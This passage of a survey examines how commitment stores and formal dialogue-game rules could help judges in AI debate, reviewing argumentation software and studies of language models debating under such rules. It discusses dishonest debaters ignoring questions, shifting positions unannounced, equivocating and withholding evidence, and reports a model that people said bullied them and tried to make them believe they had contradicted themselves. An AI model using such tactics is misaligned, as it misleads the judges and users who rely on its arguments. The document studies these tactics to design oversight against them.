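| Probable | There is a consistent argument, and nobody has argued for the opposite |
| Confirmed | In addition, nobody has argued against any of the argument's premises |
| Certain | The statement is a logical truth |

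In their example, one participant argues that a chemical causes cancer in people because it does so in rats. Nobody has objected yet, so the community labels the claim "confirmed". A second participant replies that the human body produces the chemical naturally, and that such chemicals do not cause cancer. Both the claim and its negation are now "plausible". A third observes that rats also produce the chemical naturally and still get cancer from it, which contradicts the second participant's generalization. Yet both labels stay "plausible", because under these rules they depend on whether anyone has objected, not on whether the objection succeeds.

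In an AI debate over a yes-or-no question, each debater would normally give a consistent argument for its own answer, so neither answer could be rated higher than "plausible". This kind of store would therefore not help the judge choose. It might be more useful for supporting claims, because nobody disputes some of them.

The system's rule on contradictions fits debate better because it forbids the most obvious unannounced changes of position but lets honest speakers correct themselves. Participants may retract a claim at any time, but they may not assert a statement and later assert its negation without retracting it first. They may also qualify a claim that meets an objection by adding a condition to the argument.

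The rule still lets Olga deny that the car is safe, even if she has accepted that it has an airbag and that every car with an airbag is safe, because she never asserted that the car was safe. It also applies only to assertions, which participants make when they find their argument compelling, and not to the weaker move of proposing a claim.

The second system is the Experts' Dialogue Game, from *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025). It is based on 14 publications about how medical experts communicate. Twelve of these mention passing knowledge between experts as a requirement, but only five mention a way to resolve disagreements. Participants can present observations, diagnoses, recommendations and concerns, and can ask each other to explain, justify or clarify them.

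Each expert has a commitment store, and the group has a separate store of shared agreements. The main rules are:

- A new statement goes only into the speaker's store.
- When another expert agrees with it, it also goes into that expert's store and the shared store.
- If anyone then asks for an explanation, justification or clarification of it, it leaves the shared store.
- A retraction removes it from the speaker's store and the shared store.
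- When the dialogue ends, everything left in the individual stores is added to the shared store, except for statements that conflict.

The dialogue can end only when all participants consent. Anyone who objects can point to a statement that nobody has answered. Dishonest debaters in the 2019 OpenAI experiments often ignored questions, and a move like this would expose that.

The final rule treats silence as agreement, on the assumption that the experts are assertive and cooperative. In a debate with short turns, this would cause the same problem as DC's rule that silence means consent. Agreements would also be too easy to undo, because a debater who regretted a concession could remove it from the shared store just by asking for an explanation.

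Cooperative speakers also change their minds without saying so clearly. In the paper's sample conversation, a psychologist diagnoses depression and an endocrinologist suggests an underactive thyroid. The psychologist replies, "You might be right", and recommends thyroid tests. That reply is enough among colleagues, but a judge checking for unannounced changes of position would need to know whether the psychologist still thought the patient was depressed.

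### Persuasion and inquiry compared

| | Persuasion | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A conflict of opinion | A question that no participant can answer alone |
| What enters a store | Claims, reasons and concessions; in DC, also the other side's unchallenged statements | In Black and Hunter, the premises of asserted arguments; in the other systems, claims and acceptances as well |
| Whether it can leave | Usually, by retraction, though some systems restrict this or forbid it | Not in Black and Hunter or Parsons and colleagues; by retraction in the two systems with group stores |
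| How the rules treat a conflict | The speaker must resolve it, or the rules forbid it, or the opponent exploits it | Black and Hunter weigh the arguments on both sides; *Risk Agoras* requires a retraction first |
| Burden of proof | On the side that makes the claim | Shared, because anyone may supply a missing step; a speaker may still have to justify a claim |
| What ends the dialogue | One side gives up its claim or its doubt, or no legal move is left | The participants agree to stop, find a proof or run out of relevant things to say |
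| What the outcome guarantees | One side won under the rules | At best, the answer that the combined beliefs support, if everyone discloses what is relevant |

AI debate doesn't fit either column exactly. For example, both debaters have the burden of proof. In the persuasion protocol by Parsons and colleagues, a speaker fails to convince the listener if the speaker's argument is only as strong as the listener's counterargument. In a debate between two assigned answers, neither answer wins by default, and the judge has to pick one.

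### Which rules suit AI debate?

The case for inquiry rules is that designers of AI debate want it to lead to the truth. Black and Hunter had a similar aim. They wanted the agents' beliefs to determine the outcome, so that no agent could change it by arguing cleverly. If designers could rely on debaters to follow the exhaustive strategy, inquiry would be the better choice.

Giving debaters inquiry rules would not make them cooperate. Black and Hunter observe that their warrant inquiries look very similar to dialogues under Prakken's persuasion rules. In their view, the two differ in how participants choose among the legal moves. Cooperative agents reveal everything relevant, while self-interested ones pick the moves most likely to persuade. A debater with a zero-sum reward would therefore turn an inquiry into a persuasion dialogue without breaking any of its rules. The choice of rules still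 matters; Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge report in *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues* that different classes of protocol can lead to profoundly different outcomes. But rules about legal moves can't require a debater to volunteer a fact that nobody else knows it has.

Two other features of AI debate reduce the value of an inquiry. First, the debaters are often copies of the same model, so Σ₁ and Σ₂ are roughly the same, and combining them adds little. The dialogue might still help the model notice something it overlooked, but the judge would mostly learn what the model already thinks. Second, debate is supposed to save the judge time by following a single line through the tree, whereas an exhaustive inquiry covers every relevant argument.

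Inquiry rules would also be hard to apply to ordinary prose. Black and Hunter's proofs need every premise to be explicit, but as they acknowledge in *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (2008), people usually leave some out. Persuasion systems have the same difficulty, although an opponent who suspects that an unstated premise is weak has a reason to ask for it.

Persuasion rules assume that each side will defend its own position, so they don't rely on cooperation. They give each side ways to respond to the other, such as challenges and resolution demands. According to Black and Hunter, Prakken's soundness result shows that the winner under his rules is the side favoured by the arguments in the dialogue. The winner may still be wrong, because the result doesn't cover arguments that nobody made.

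Adversarial dialogues can have stronger guarantees if both sides argue from a fixed body of knowledge. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) proves soundness and completeness for dialogues in which a proponent defends a claim and an opponent raises every possible objection.

But in one kind of dialogue they study, a win shows only that the claim is possible. In their example, an inconsistent database lists Victor as teaching a graduate course, and as both teaching and assisting on an undergraduate one. Anyone who teaches a graduate course is a professor and therefore a researcher, and a teaching assistant can't be a researcher or a lecturer. The proponent claims that Victor is a researcher because he teaches the graduate course. The opponent objects that he is a teaching assistant. The proponent answers that he teaches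 the undergraduate course, so he is a lecturer and can't be an assistant, and the opponent concedes. But someone arguing that Victor is a teaching assistant could win in the same way, so the result of either dialogue could easily mislead a judge who saw only that one.

Persuasion rules suit the main part of an AI debate better than inquiry rules, because their protections still work when a debater is trying to win. Debate could still borrow some parts of inquiry systems that don't depend on goodwill, such as a query store. This could list the points each debater still has to establish, which would help judges who lose track of unanswered objections. The evidence from language models does not settle which set is better. The protocol closer to inquiry, in which two AI consultants work towards a consensus, beat debate only with the weakest judge.

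### An inquiry before the debate

Designers could also use inquiry rules first and persuasion rules second. Two copies of the model would hold an inquiry into the background facts and the meanings of important terms, and statements that both accepted would go into a shared store. The copies would then receive opposing answers and argue under persuasion rules, with the shared statements as concessions by both sides. Barnes and colleagues suggest an informal version of this, in which debaters build up a pool of accepted claims before the main debate.

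This would help most with equivocation. In the debate about prime numbers, the inquiry could settle whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, so the dishonest debater could no longer switch between the two meanings. The participants couldn't foresee every term that would matter, so debaters would still need cross-examination for the rest.

Several formal dialogue frameworks already combine inquiry and persuasion, usually by embedding one dialogue in another. Shaheen and colleagues describe a framework by Black and Atkinson in which agents use inquiry to decide what to believe and persuasion to decide what to do. Once the agents have given all their arguments, the one that proposed the discussion makes the final choice according to its own preferences. *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion* (Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, 2012) describes a working system in which agents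 hold inquiries while reasoning about what to do.

This division of labour suits a question like where to go on vacation, because two people can agree on the facts and still want different things. It works less well for factual questions, where debaters dispute the facts that decide the answer. A debater defending a false answer would accept harmless background facts and reject the decisive ones. Shaheen and colleagues also describe a closer precedent, a system by Bex and colleagues for criminal investigators. It combines inquiry and persuasion in an adversarial setting, where each investigator argues for a preferred explanation of the case.

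The participants also need rules for moving from one type of dialogue to the other. Parsons and colleagues assume that agents first use a separate control dialogue to agree to hold an inquiry, an idea they take from *Games That Agents Play* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002). In AI debate, the designers could decide when to switch. If the debaters could decide, a losing debater could ask to return to inquiry, where its contradictions would no longer count against it.

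The timing of the model's instructions also matters. If the patient's agent knew during the inquiry that it would later have to argue for a mammogram, it would have a reason to keep quiet about the pregnancy. It would have less reason if the designers assigned the answers after the inquiry. A capable model might still guess which answer it would have to defend, or expect a debate and avoid committing itself to anything.

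Agreement between copies of the same model is also weak evidence of truth, because they are likely to share the same mistakes. If both debaters had to treat every statement in the shared store as settled, a false one would be hard to remove. They would need a way to withdraw from an agreement by telling the judge which statement they now reject and why, and the judge should still be able to see the original agreement.

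The persuasion phase should begin with only the shared store. Black and Hunter keep the same commitment stores through all the inquiries embedded in a dialogue, which is harmless while the agents are cooperating. But if those stores carried over into a debate, an agent that had honestly reported evidence for both answers would start the debate with contradictory commitments. An agent that expected this would have a reason to report evidence for only one answer.

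## What software ran these dialogue games before language models?

Before language models, some researchers wrote programs for a single dialogue game, such as DE, while others built general platforms that read a game's rules from a file. Both kinds could update commitment stores and reject illegal moves. But they could find a contradiction only if someone had put the statements into a form the software could compare, or had marked the conflict by hand.

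### A language for writing down the rules

Wells and Reed designed the Dialogue Game Description Language (DGDL) so that different programs could share the rules of a game (*A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue*, 2012). A DGDL description sets up the players, turns and commitment stores, then lists the moves with their conditions and effects. It can also include rules that apply after every move or turn, such as a rule for ending the game.

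A resolution demand for an explicit contradiction would look like this in DGDL:

```
{Resolve, {p},
  { if { inspect(in, {p}, CS, listener)
       & inspect(in, {!p}, CS, listener) }
    then { { move(mandate, next, Withdraw, {p}) }
        || { move(mandate, next, Withdraw, {!p}) } } } };
```

The first line gives the move and the statement p it concerns. The condition is true when the listener's commitment store (CS) contains both p and its negation, !p. The listener must then withdraw one of them in the next move.

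This rule is stricter than the ones Wells and Reed wrote. Their version of PPD checks that the opponent has conceded two statements, but not that the statements conflict, so a player can demand that the opponent give up one of two compatible claims. In their version of Hamblin's game, the move has no condition, so a player can make the opponent deny or withdraw any statement.

DGDL has no language for the content of statements, so a statement such as p is only a label. When a rule depends on whether one statement follows from another, an outside program has to check. ARG-tech (2014), the University of Dundee's Centre for Argument Technology, wrote a version of Walton's game CB in DGDL+, a revised form of the language. This version uses a theorem prover to determine whether one statement follows from another in a single step. ARG-tech's file for the games of Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge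 relies on outside code even to check whether q is the negation of p.

Unusually, CB gives the win to whichever player has more commitments when the game reaches its turn limit. This rule would count against the evasive debaters in the 2019 OpenAI experiments, but it would also reward a debater for making irrelevant claims. In an extension called CB+, players risk losing the points they have scored if they deny being committed to something that follows from their other commitments.

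Rewriting the older games in DGDL exposed gaps in their rules. Hamblin's game and DC have no rule for ending a dialogue or picking a winner, and PPD has no rule for how dark-side commitments get into a player's hidden store. CB doesn't specify how players establish the thesis they are defending, and programmers filled that gap differently, so the same dialogue could have different winners in different versions. In Wells and Reed's version, a player loses by withdrawing their first commitment, while in ARG-tech's version, a player wins if the opponent accepts something that implies the player's first commitment in one step.

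One rule in ARG-tech's file also mistakenly ends the game without naming a winner when the listener should win, and makes the speaker the listener. Checking the file against DGDL's grammar can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the grammar only defines the form a rule must have. Anyone who wrote rules for AI debate in such a language would still have to test them on sample dialogues.

### Running a game and saving it as a graph

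The Dialogue Game Execution Platform (DGEP), which Bex, Lawrence and Reed (2014) describe in *Generalising argument dialogue with the Dialogue Game Execution Platform*, runs games written in DGDL. The 2015 documentation, ARG-tech's *The Dialogue Game Execution Platform (DGEP)*, lists nine games, including DC, PPD, RPD and Prakken's. A dialogue goes as follows:

1. An application asks the platform to start a dialogue under one of the games.
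2. Each participant joins in a particular role.
3. The platform sends back the moves that are legal for that participant.
4. The participant picks a move and fills in any blanks with text.
5. The platform carries out the move and updates the list of legal moves.

One move in the documentation begins "I disagree with 'Britain should disarm' because", and the participant types the reason. The platform saves the result in the Argument Interchange Format (AIF), which represents arguments as a graph so that different programs can read them. The graph for this exchange has nine nodes:

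- Two contain the statements, "Britain should disarm" and the reason against it.
- Three represent the participants' speech acts.
- Three show what each speech act does: two assert a statement and one contradicts.
- One represents the conflict between the reason and the original statement.

The platform adds the conflict node because the participant chose a move for disagreeing. It does not compare the two statements, so it would record a conflict even if the participant typed a reason that supported disarmament. If a debater contradicted itself through an ordinary claim, the graph would show only another assertion.

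According to Wells and Reed, the original AIF could represent finished arguments but not the dialogues that produced them. DGEP's graphs partly fix this by including speech-act nodes. DGEP can also return a transcript of every move so far, which would let a judge see statements that a debater had since retracted.

People could use DGEP through a web interface called Arvina. Janier, Snaith and colleagues wrote a mediation game in DGDL and made it available through Arvina (*A System for Dispute Mediation*). Like AI debate, mediation adds a third participant to the two who disagree, but a mediator doesn't pick a winner.

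The platform shows little sign of recent work. Its documentation is still a draft from August 2015, and ARG-tech last updated its download page, *The Dialogue Game Description Language (DGDL)*, in September 2021. Open Argumentation Platform's GitHub project of the same name provides separate tools for the language. In 2014, Yuan, Manandhar and Wells observed that industry had made little use of dialogue games, partly because developers lacked tools and methods for building and evaluating them.

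### Programs for a single game

Yuan's earlier program, which debated students under DE, had only that game's rules built in. Students chose their moves and statements from menus, so the program had a formal version of everything they said and could find contradictions without interpreting English.

*Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, presents their Java program for two people arguing about what to do. Under its protocol, PARMA, a full position states the current circumstances, an action, the new circumstances the action would bring about, the goal they would achieve and the value that goal would promote. The other player can deny any of these five parts, propose a different action or point out a side effect.

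The program checks the conditions for each move before accepting it. For example, a player can deny a claim about the circumstances only if the opponent is committed to it. After each legal move, the program displays the speaker's commitment store.

PARMA's stores contain more information than Hamblin's. Each entry includes the move that created it and a status: 1 for commitment to a statement, −1 for commitment to its negation, and 0 for no commitment. A separate history lists every move the players attempted, including illegal ones. A judge could use these records to tell whether Paul had once called his car safe, which his final store in the earlier example did not show.

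However, the program leaves players to compare the stores and spot conflicts themselves. To make a claim about the circumstances, a player only has to have joined the dialogue, so players can claim one thing and later claim the opposite. The stores also include conversational fillers such as "well" and "so". A program that compared entries word for word would treat "well, the hotel is full" and "the hotel is full" as different statements.

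Atkinson and colleagues found the program hard for casual users, who had to know the underlying theory to choose the right attack. Uncooperative players could also stall the discussion with legal but unhelpful moves. They then built PARMENIDES, a website that takes each user through a justification for an action and lets them disagree at set points. This showed exactly what each user rejected, but users couldn't put forward positive arguments of their own.

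*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) also fixed the arguments in advance. In its system, X-CORE, vehicles argue about who has right of way, using arguments such as "I am an ambulance". Each argument comes with a function that tests whether it is true of the vehicle using it. These tests catch even consistent lies, but only about facts that a program can check directly.

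In a user study, people steered through a shared space while avoiding software agents. Explanations taken from the agents' dialogues improved people's performance more when the rules were more complex. A record of a debate might likewise help judges most when the argument is hard to follow, but the people in this study were not judging an argument.

### A shared memory instead of two stores

Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi (2023), in *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation*, designed a programming language, tcla, in which all speakers share one memory, a graph whose points are arguments and whose arrows show which arguments attack which. Speakers can add or remove arguments, check whether an argument is present, or test whether it survives the attacks on it. A web interface runs the program one step at a time and shows on a timeline when each argument was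 in the memory.

In one example, a farmer, an oyster farmer and a state official debate the use of fertiliser. The user writes out their seven arguments and the attacks between them beforehand. The program stops anyone from attacking an argument before it has appeared.

This would need changes to work as a commitment store. The memory doesn't record who added an argument, and any speaker can remove anyone's arguments. Bistarelli and colleagues also define a debate so that no speaker's arguments attack each other, which assumes the consistency that a judge would want to check. In their two-player game, each argument may attack only the one just before it, so a player who notices that the opponent's latest argument contradicts an earlier one can attack only the latest.

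### Matching symbols and reading prose

| Software | What it stored | What it checked | Who supplied the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEP | The stores each game required, and a graph of the moves | Whether a move was legal | Participants typed them |
| DE program | Assertions and concessions | Legality, contradictions and one-step consequences | The designers wrote them and students chose from menus |
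| PARMA | Commitments with a status, and all attempted moves | Whether the conditions for a move held | Players typed them into fixed types of move |
| X-CORE | A fixed set of arguments and the dialogue's history | Whether an argument was legal and true of the speaker | The designers |
| tcla | One graph of arguments and attacks | Whether an argument was present and survived attack | The user, in a formal program |

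Once statements are in a formal language, a program can look for contradictions by matching symbols. *Final review and report on formal argumentation system* (Amgoud, Bodenstaff and colleagues, 2006) defines a set of formulas as inconsistent if it contains a formula and its negation. This test alone would miss Olga's contradiction, because no two of her statements are negations of each other. She denies only what her two concessions about airbags imply together.

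Amgoud and colleagues also define the closure of a set, which is the set plus everything that follows from it by rules without exceptions. A program that computed the closure of Olga's store would add "the car is safe" and could then compare that with "the car is not safe".

Debaters who write ordinary prose don't supply the formulas that either method needs. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which a prosecutor says that a murder suspect's ID card was near the scene. The suspect says that someone had stolen it, and later that he was at another facility at the time of the murder. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without an ID card.

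The suspect's two statements conflict, but neither is the negation of the other. A program could find the conflict only if it had formal versions of both statements and of the facility's entry rule. It would also have to identify the stolen card as the one needed at the door. In the older systems, a person would have had to write all this down.

### The cost of checking and choosing

Governatori and colleagues use the example to introduce a different problem, which is how players should choose what to reveal. In their game, the players know the same facts, but each also has private rules. Playing a rule makes it public, so the other side can use it too. The proponent tries to prove a claim, and the opponent tries to block it by proving the opposite.

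Suppose a, d and f are known facts and the proponent wants to prove b. The players have these private rules:

- The proponent has "if a then b", "if d then c" and "if c then b".
- The opponent has "if c then e" and "if e and f then not b".

The proponent can win by playing only "if a then b". Playing the other two rules as well would be a mistake, because they establish c, which lets the opponent derive e and then "not b".

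With different private rules, a player can do better by saying more. Suppose the proponent has "if a then b" and "if d then not c", while the opponent has "if f then c" and "if c and d then not b". If the proponent plays only the first rule, the opponent can establish c and block the proof of b. If the proponent plays both rules, the second stops the opponent from establishing c.

Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing which rules to play at a given turn is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If both players knew all the rules, they would have nothing to choose, and a single calculation would settle the game.

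This result concerns the debater's choice of what to say, whereas a judge using a commitment store only has to check what the debaters have already said. The cost of that depends on the logic:

| Task | Who faces it | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Find a statement and its negation in a store | Judge or referee program | About one pass through the store |
| Work out what follows from public facts and rules in Governatori and colleagues' logic | Judge or referee program | Proportional to the size of the facts and rules |
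| Decide whether statements in ordinary propositional logic can all be true | Judge or referee program | NP-complete |
| Decide whether a set of beliefs contains an argument for a claim in propositional logic | Debater | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as Parsons and colleagues proved |
| Choose which private rules to reveal | Debater | NP-complete |

These limits describe how the required computation grows as the problem gets larger, and AI debates can be short. In debates as short as Carro and colleagues', a debater's store might contain only a few dozen simple statements, which a modern solver could usually test for consistency in well under a second. Translating the debater's prose into those statements would take much more work, and a mistake could create a false contradiction or hide a real one.

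## What happens when language models debate under these rules?

Language models can read ordinary prose and decide what moves and statements it contains, a task that older software left to people. Researchers can therefore run a formal dialogue game on free text. Two studies have done this with models as debaters, one using Prakken's rules and the other using DE. In both, the models could hold a long argument within the rules, but neither study counted how often a debater contradicted its earlier statements.

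### How PERSUASIO keeps its stores

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and language models debate under rules adapted from Prakken's. Speakers have six moves. They can claim a statement, ask why, concede, give reasons, retract, or use "question" to ask for the other side's view of a statement without asking for reasons.

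Each turn contains up to five sentences. A language model labels every sentence as one of the six moves, using the two previous turns as context. It needs the context because a sentence that offers a reason counts as "giving reasons" only if the other side has just asked for some, and otherwise counts as a claim. Separate calls to the model then update the speaker's commitment store:

| Move | What the model has to decide | What happens |
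|---|---|---|
| Claim, or give reasons | Whether the store already contains this statement or a similar one | If not, the statement enters the store |
| Concede | Whether the sentence accepts one of the opponent's commitments | If so, the statement enters the store |
| Concede | Whether it accepts the opponent's initial claim | If so, the debate ends and the opponent wins |
| Retract | Whether it withdraws the speaker's own initial claim | If so, the debate ends and the opponent wins |
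| Retract | Whether it withdraws any other commitments, and which | Those commitments leave the store |

Robinson and colleagues write that commitments "enforce dialogical consistency", but none of the checks they describe tests for contradictions. A debater could claim a statement and later claim its negation, and both could be in its commitment store without any consequence. PERSUASIO follows Prakken's basic rules here, since they don't prohibit contradictions either, and it doesn't use his optional rule against inconsistency. It also has no resolution demand, so an opponent who noticed a contradiction could only mention it in an ordinary claim or question.

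The first check in the table could also hide a change of position, because two statements can be similar without meaning the same thing. Suppose a debater says that the state should pay for most health care, and later that it should pay for all of it. If the model classifies the second statement as similar to the first, it discards the second, and the store doesn't record the change.

PERSUASIO uses the commitment stores mainly as reminders. Each model receives both sides' commitments before its turn, and its prompt includes an instruction to stay consistent with its own. This might well prevent accidental contradictions, but Robinson and colleagues ran no debates without the stores for comparison.

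### The debates and the two rankings

The experiment had 22 debaters. Thirteen were computer science undergraduates at the University of Liverpool. The other nine were versions of three models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated in three set-ups:

- In the base set-up, the model wrote its reply directly.
- In the multi-agent set-up, separate calls to the model drafted three sentences for every kind of reply that the rules allowed, and another call picked the most persuasive ones.
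- In the third set-up, the multi-agent system could also look up political arguments in a database.

All 192 debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between two people. The students didn't know whether their opponent was human. A debate was a draw if nobody had won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part.

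Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters in two ways. The "logical" ranking used wins and losses under the rules, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. For the "subjective" ranking, 3,234 crowdworkers compared pairs of excerpts from different debates and said which of two speakers was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 judgements.

Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each debater i has a strength θᵢ and beats debater j with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). The rankings use the strengths that best fit the results.

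The models took the first nine places in the crowd's ranking. Under the formal rules, a student came first. Robinson and colleagues write that people held six of the top ten places, although their table shows five. The crowd's top two systems, the database versions of GPT-4o and Grok-3, fell to 13th and 14th. The student whom the crowd ranked last came tenth.

The agreement between the rankings was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

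Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' rhetorical polish does not reliably go with logical soundness. But the models still did better than the people on average, even under the formal rules:

| | Crowd's ranking | Ranking under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Places held by the nine model set-ups | 1 to 9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 12, 13 and 14 |
| Average place of the models | 5.0 | 8.0 |
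| Average place of the people | 16.0 | 13.9 |

The last eight places in the formal ranking all went to students. The models' lead over people shrank, but it didn't disappear.

The students' rankings are also uncertain. They filled 60 debating slots between them, an average of fewer than five debates each, while the model set-ups averaged 36. Mistral Medium's base version ranked second without ever debating a person. Robinson and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no significance tests.

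### Who decides that a debater has lost

The larger problem is that a PERSUASIO debater loses only by accepting the opponent's initial claim or withdrawing its own. A debater that does neither can't lose, so it gets at least half a point from every debate, however bad its arguments are.

Each model also decided for itself whether it had made a losing move. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people in ordinary arguments recognise for themselves when they have lost. They acknowledge that some models may be too ready to concede and others too reluctant, which would distort the results. Tan and colleagues argued with models directly and found large differences in how readily the models conceded.

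The prompts also discouraged conceding by ranking the six moves by persuasiveness, with conceding and retracting tied for last. For the students, GPT-4o decided whether a sentence was a concession, although it labelled only about two-thirds of a small test set correctly.

Paul and Olga's argument about the car shows how this can affect a ranking. Suppose Paul's initial claim is that his car is safe, and Olga's is that it isn't. Olga concedes that the car has an airbag and that every car with an airbag is safe, but still insists that Paul's car is unsafe. Under DC, Paul could demand that she resolve the conflict. Under PERSUASIO's rules, Olga can continue until turn 40 and get a draw, which gives her at least as much credit as Paul even though she contradicted herself. If Paul instead admits that he overstated his case, and that the car is safe only at normal speeds, the model may count this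 as withdrawing his initial claim, in which case he loses and gets no credit for correcting himself.

The "logical" ranking therefore partly measures reluctance to concede. The steps that decide the winner don't test whether a debater's reasons support its conclusion or are consistent with each other. The time limit may also have helped the students, since people type slowly and they got half a point when a debate ran out of time. Robinson and colleagues don't say how many debates were draws, so it is hard to tell how much of the ranking comes from concessions.

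Models may also be poor judges of whether an answer helps or hurts the speaker. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, tested models on cross-examinations from three American criminal trials, including O.J. Simpson's. In one example, a lawyer questions a flight attendant about whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once "corrected" one. Zheng and colleagues argue that this evasion helps her, at least until someone exposes an inconsistency, but GPT-4o judged that it hurt her. Larger models generally agreed with people more closely. Models trained to reason step by step often did worse, partly because they had trouble with witnesses who contradicted themselves. A model that misjudges a witness's answer could also misjudge whether its own answer concedes the debate.

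We can't use the crowd's ranking to judge whether debaters kept their commitments, because crowdworkers saw only four consecutive turns of each debate. They couldn't have noticed a speaker conceding a point early on and denying it 20 turns later. They also agreed little with each other about individual pairs (alpha of 0.19), although most groups of crowdworkers produced much the same overall ranking.

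Researchers could learn more from the debates that Robinson and colleagues have published by having a separate judge decide which concessions gave up the initial claim, and by counting the contradictions among each debater's commitments. If debaters who often contradicted themselves still ranked highly, that would show the formal ranking fails to reward consistency. The debates could not show whether the rules favour true answers, because the topic is a political question without an agreed answer.

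### GPT-4 Turbo with the DE rules

In the second study, de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, which Yuan had helped to design two decades earlier. There were 51 debates:

- In 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo with the DE rules.
- In 10, a person debated ordinary ChatGPT.
- In 13, GPT-4 Turbo debated GPT-4, and both had the DE rules.

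The human participants chose topics they had strong opinions about, from whether cats are better than dogs to whether cannabis should be legal in the UK. The model worked out the person's position and took the opposite one. On each turn, it also wrote down its own position and strategy and what it thought the person's were. Its prompt on later turns included these notes.

In early tests, the original DE rules gave GPT-4 Turbo too little guidance about conceding, and it was too combative, sometimes questioning every statement a person made. The earlier program that debated students under DE had fixed rules for withdrawing or accepting statements, but GPT-4 Turbo had only its instructions. The researchers therefore limited the number of questions it could ask and told it to say "I concede" when it ran out of arguments or could not refute the other side.

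They also turned the resolution demand into one of the model's strategies. If the model noticed a contradiction, or the person accused it of one, it had to choose between the conflicting statements or ask the person to choose. Unlike the 2003 experiments, these had no separate referee program, so the same model had to notice the contradiction, decide whether a demand was justified and follow the rules.

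The notes were a weak substitute for a commitment store. The prompt instructed the model to work out the current statement under debate on each turn, which might "change and expand across turns". Because the speaker rewrote the notes every turn, they could change along with its position. One debate began with whether it is wise for a couple to have children, but the speakers later turned to extinction and overpopulation. A store would have kept the original claim, so a judge could have seen that the later arguments were about something else.

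One participant reported that the model tried to make them contradict themselves, or at least believe that they had. Six others made similar complaints, including that it "tried to bully" them. These complaints recall the false contradictions that Yuan and colleagues found in DC. Participants could have checked whether they had contradicted themselves if they had seen a list of their commitments.

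People rated the version with DE rules as more persuasive than ChatGPT (3.8 against 3.1 out of 5). De Wynter and Yuan also report that 11% of people changed their minds after debating the DE version, compared with 3% for ChatGPT. But 11% of 28 debates is three people, and 3% is impossible for the ten people who debated ChatGPT, since one person would be 10%. Even if none of those ten changed their minds, the difference could easily be due to chance. If three of the 38 people were going to change their minds whichever system they faced, all three would be in the group of 28 about 39% of the time.

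The figures for who won are also inconsistent. Independent annotators pick the human as the winner in 44% of the DE debates and 30% of the ChatGPT ones in one part of the paper, but in 29% and 50% in another. In the conference version, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) again conclude that models can sway participants and audiences.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DE. ChatGPT had its own hidden instructions and at first refused to debate, while GPT-4 Turbo had strategy instructions that the researchers had tuned for debating.

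People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates with the DE version, but only about three said afterwards that they had changed their minds. So most of those who conceded had accepted a position in the debate without adopting it. Some may have wanted to stop, since the researchers connect these concessions with people dropping out. A commitment store would record all ten concessions the same way.

### A separate adjudicator

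A separate model can decide whether a debater has lost an argument. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) introduces a system called CHAL, in which such a model rules on each exchange and the debaters must revise their positions accordingly.

Each CHAL debater argues from an assigned outlook, such as empiricism, and keeps a structured record of its main thesis and the definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims that support it. Each item has a label, a strength between 0 and 1, and links to the items it depends on. Giovannelli and Kent call this a belief record, but opponents can read it and attack any item, so it works much like a commitment store.

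In each round:

1. The debaters challenge specific items in each other's records.
2. The defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or defers it.
3. The adjudicator scores both sides and rules for the one that is ahead by a set margin. If neither is, the challenge is unresolved.
4. The defender revises its record. If the challenge succeeded, it must weaken at least one item. If the challenge is unresolved, it must add a note of uncertainty.

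A debater therefore can't protect its position just by refusing to concede. Weakening one item can also weaken others, because no claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If Olga's opponent undermined her definition of "safe", every claim that relied on it might weaken too.

CHAL also rewards some retractions. Under the default settings, a thesis with n claims of average strength s̄ has strength s̄ × n/(n + 1). Suppose a debater has three claims with strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their average is about 0.67, so the thesis has strength 0.5. If the debater retracts the weakest claim, the average rises to 0.9 and the strength of the thesis rises to 0.6. The system estimates the effect of such a retraction and shows the estimate to the debater before the debater revises its position.

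This is the opposite of PERSUASIO's advice that retracting is the least persuasive thing a speaker can do. It would encourage an honest debater to withdraw a mistake openly. But a dishonest debater could also benefit by making many doubtful claims and dropping the ones its opponent refuted. CHAL marks a retracted item with a strength of 0 instead of deleting it, so a judge could at least count how many claims a debater had abandoned.

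The adjudicator has a large influence on the result. In one experiment, an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debated whether free will exists, ten times with each version of the adjudicator. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored arguments on logic alone, and the believer did better when it scored them only on duty-based ethics, although the arguments were similar. OpenAI's o4-mini played both debaters and the adjudicator in every run, and the question has no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show which adjudicator was more accurate.

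### A stance kept outside the model

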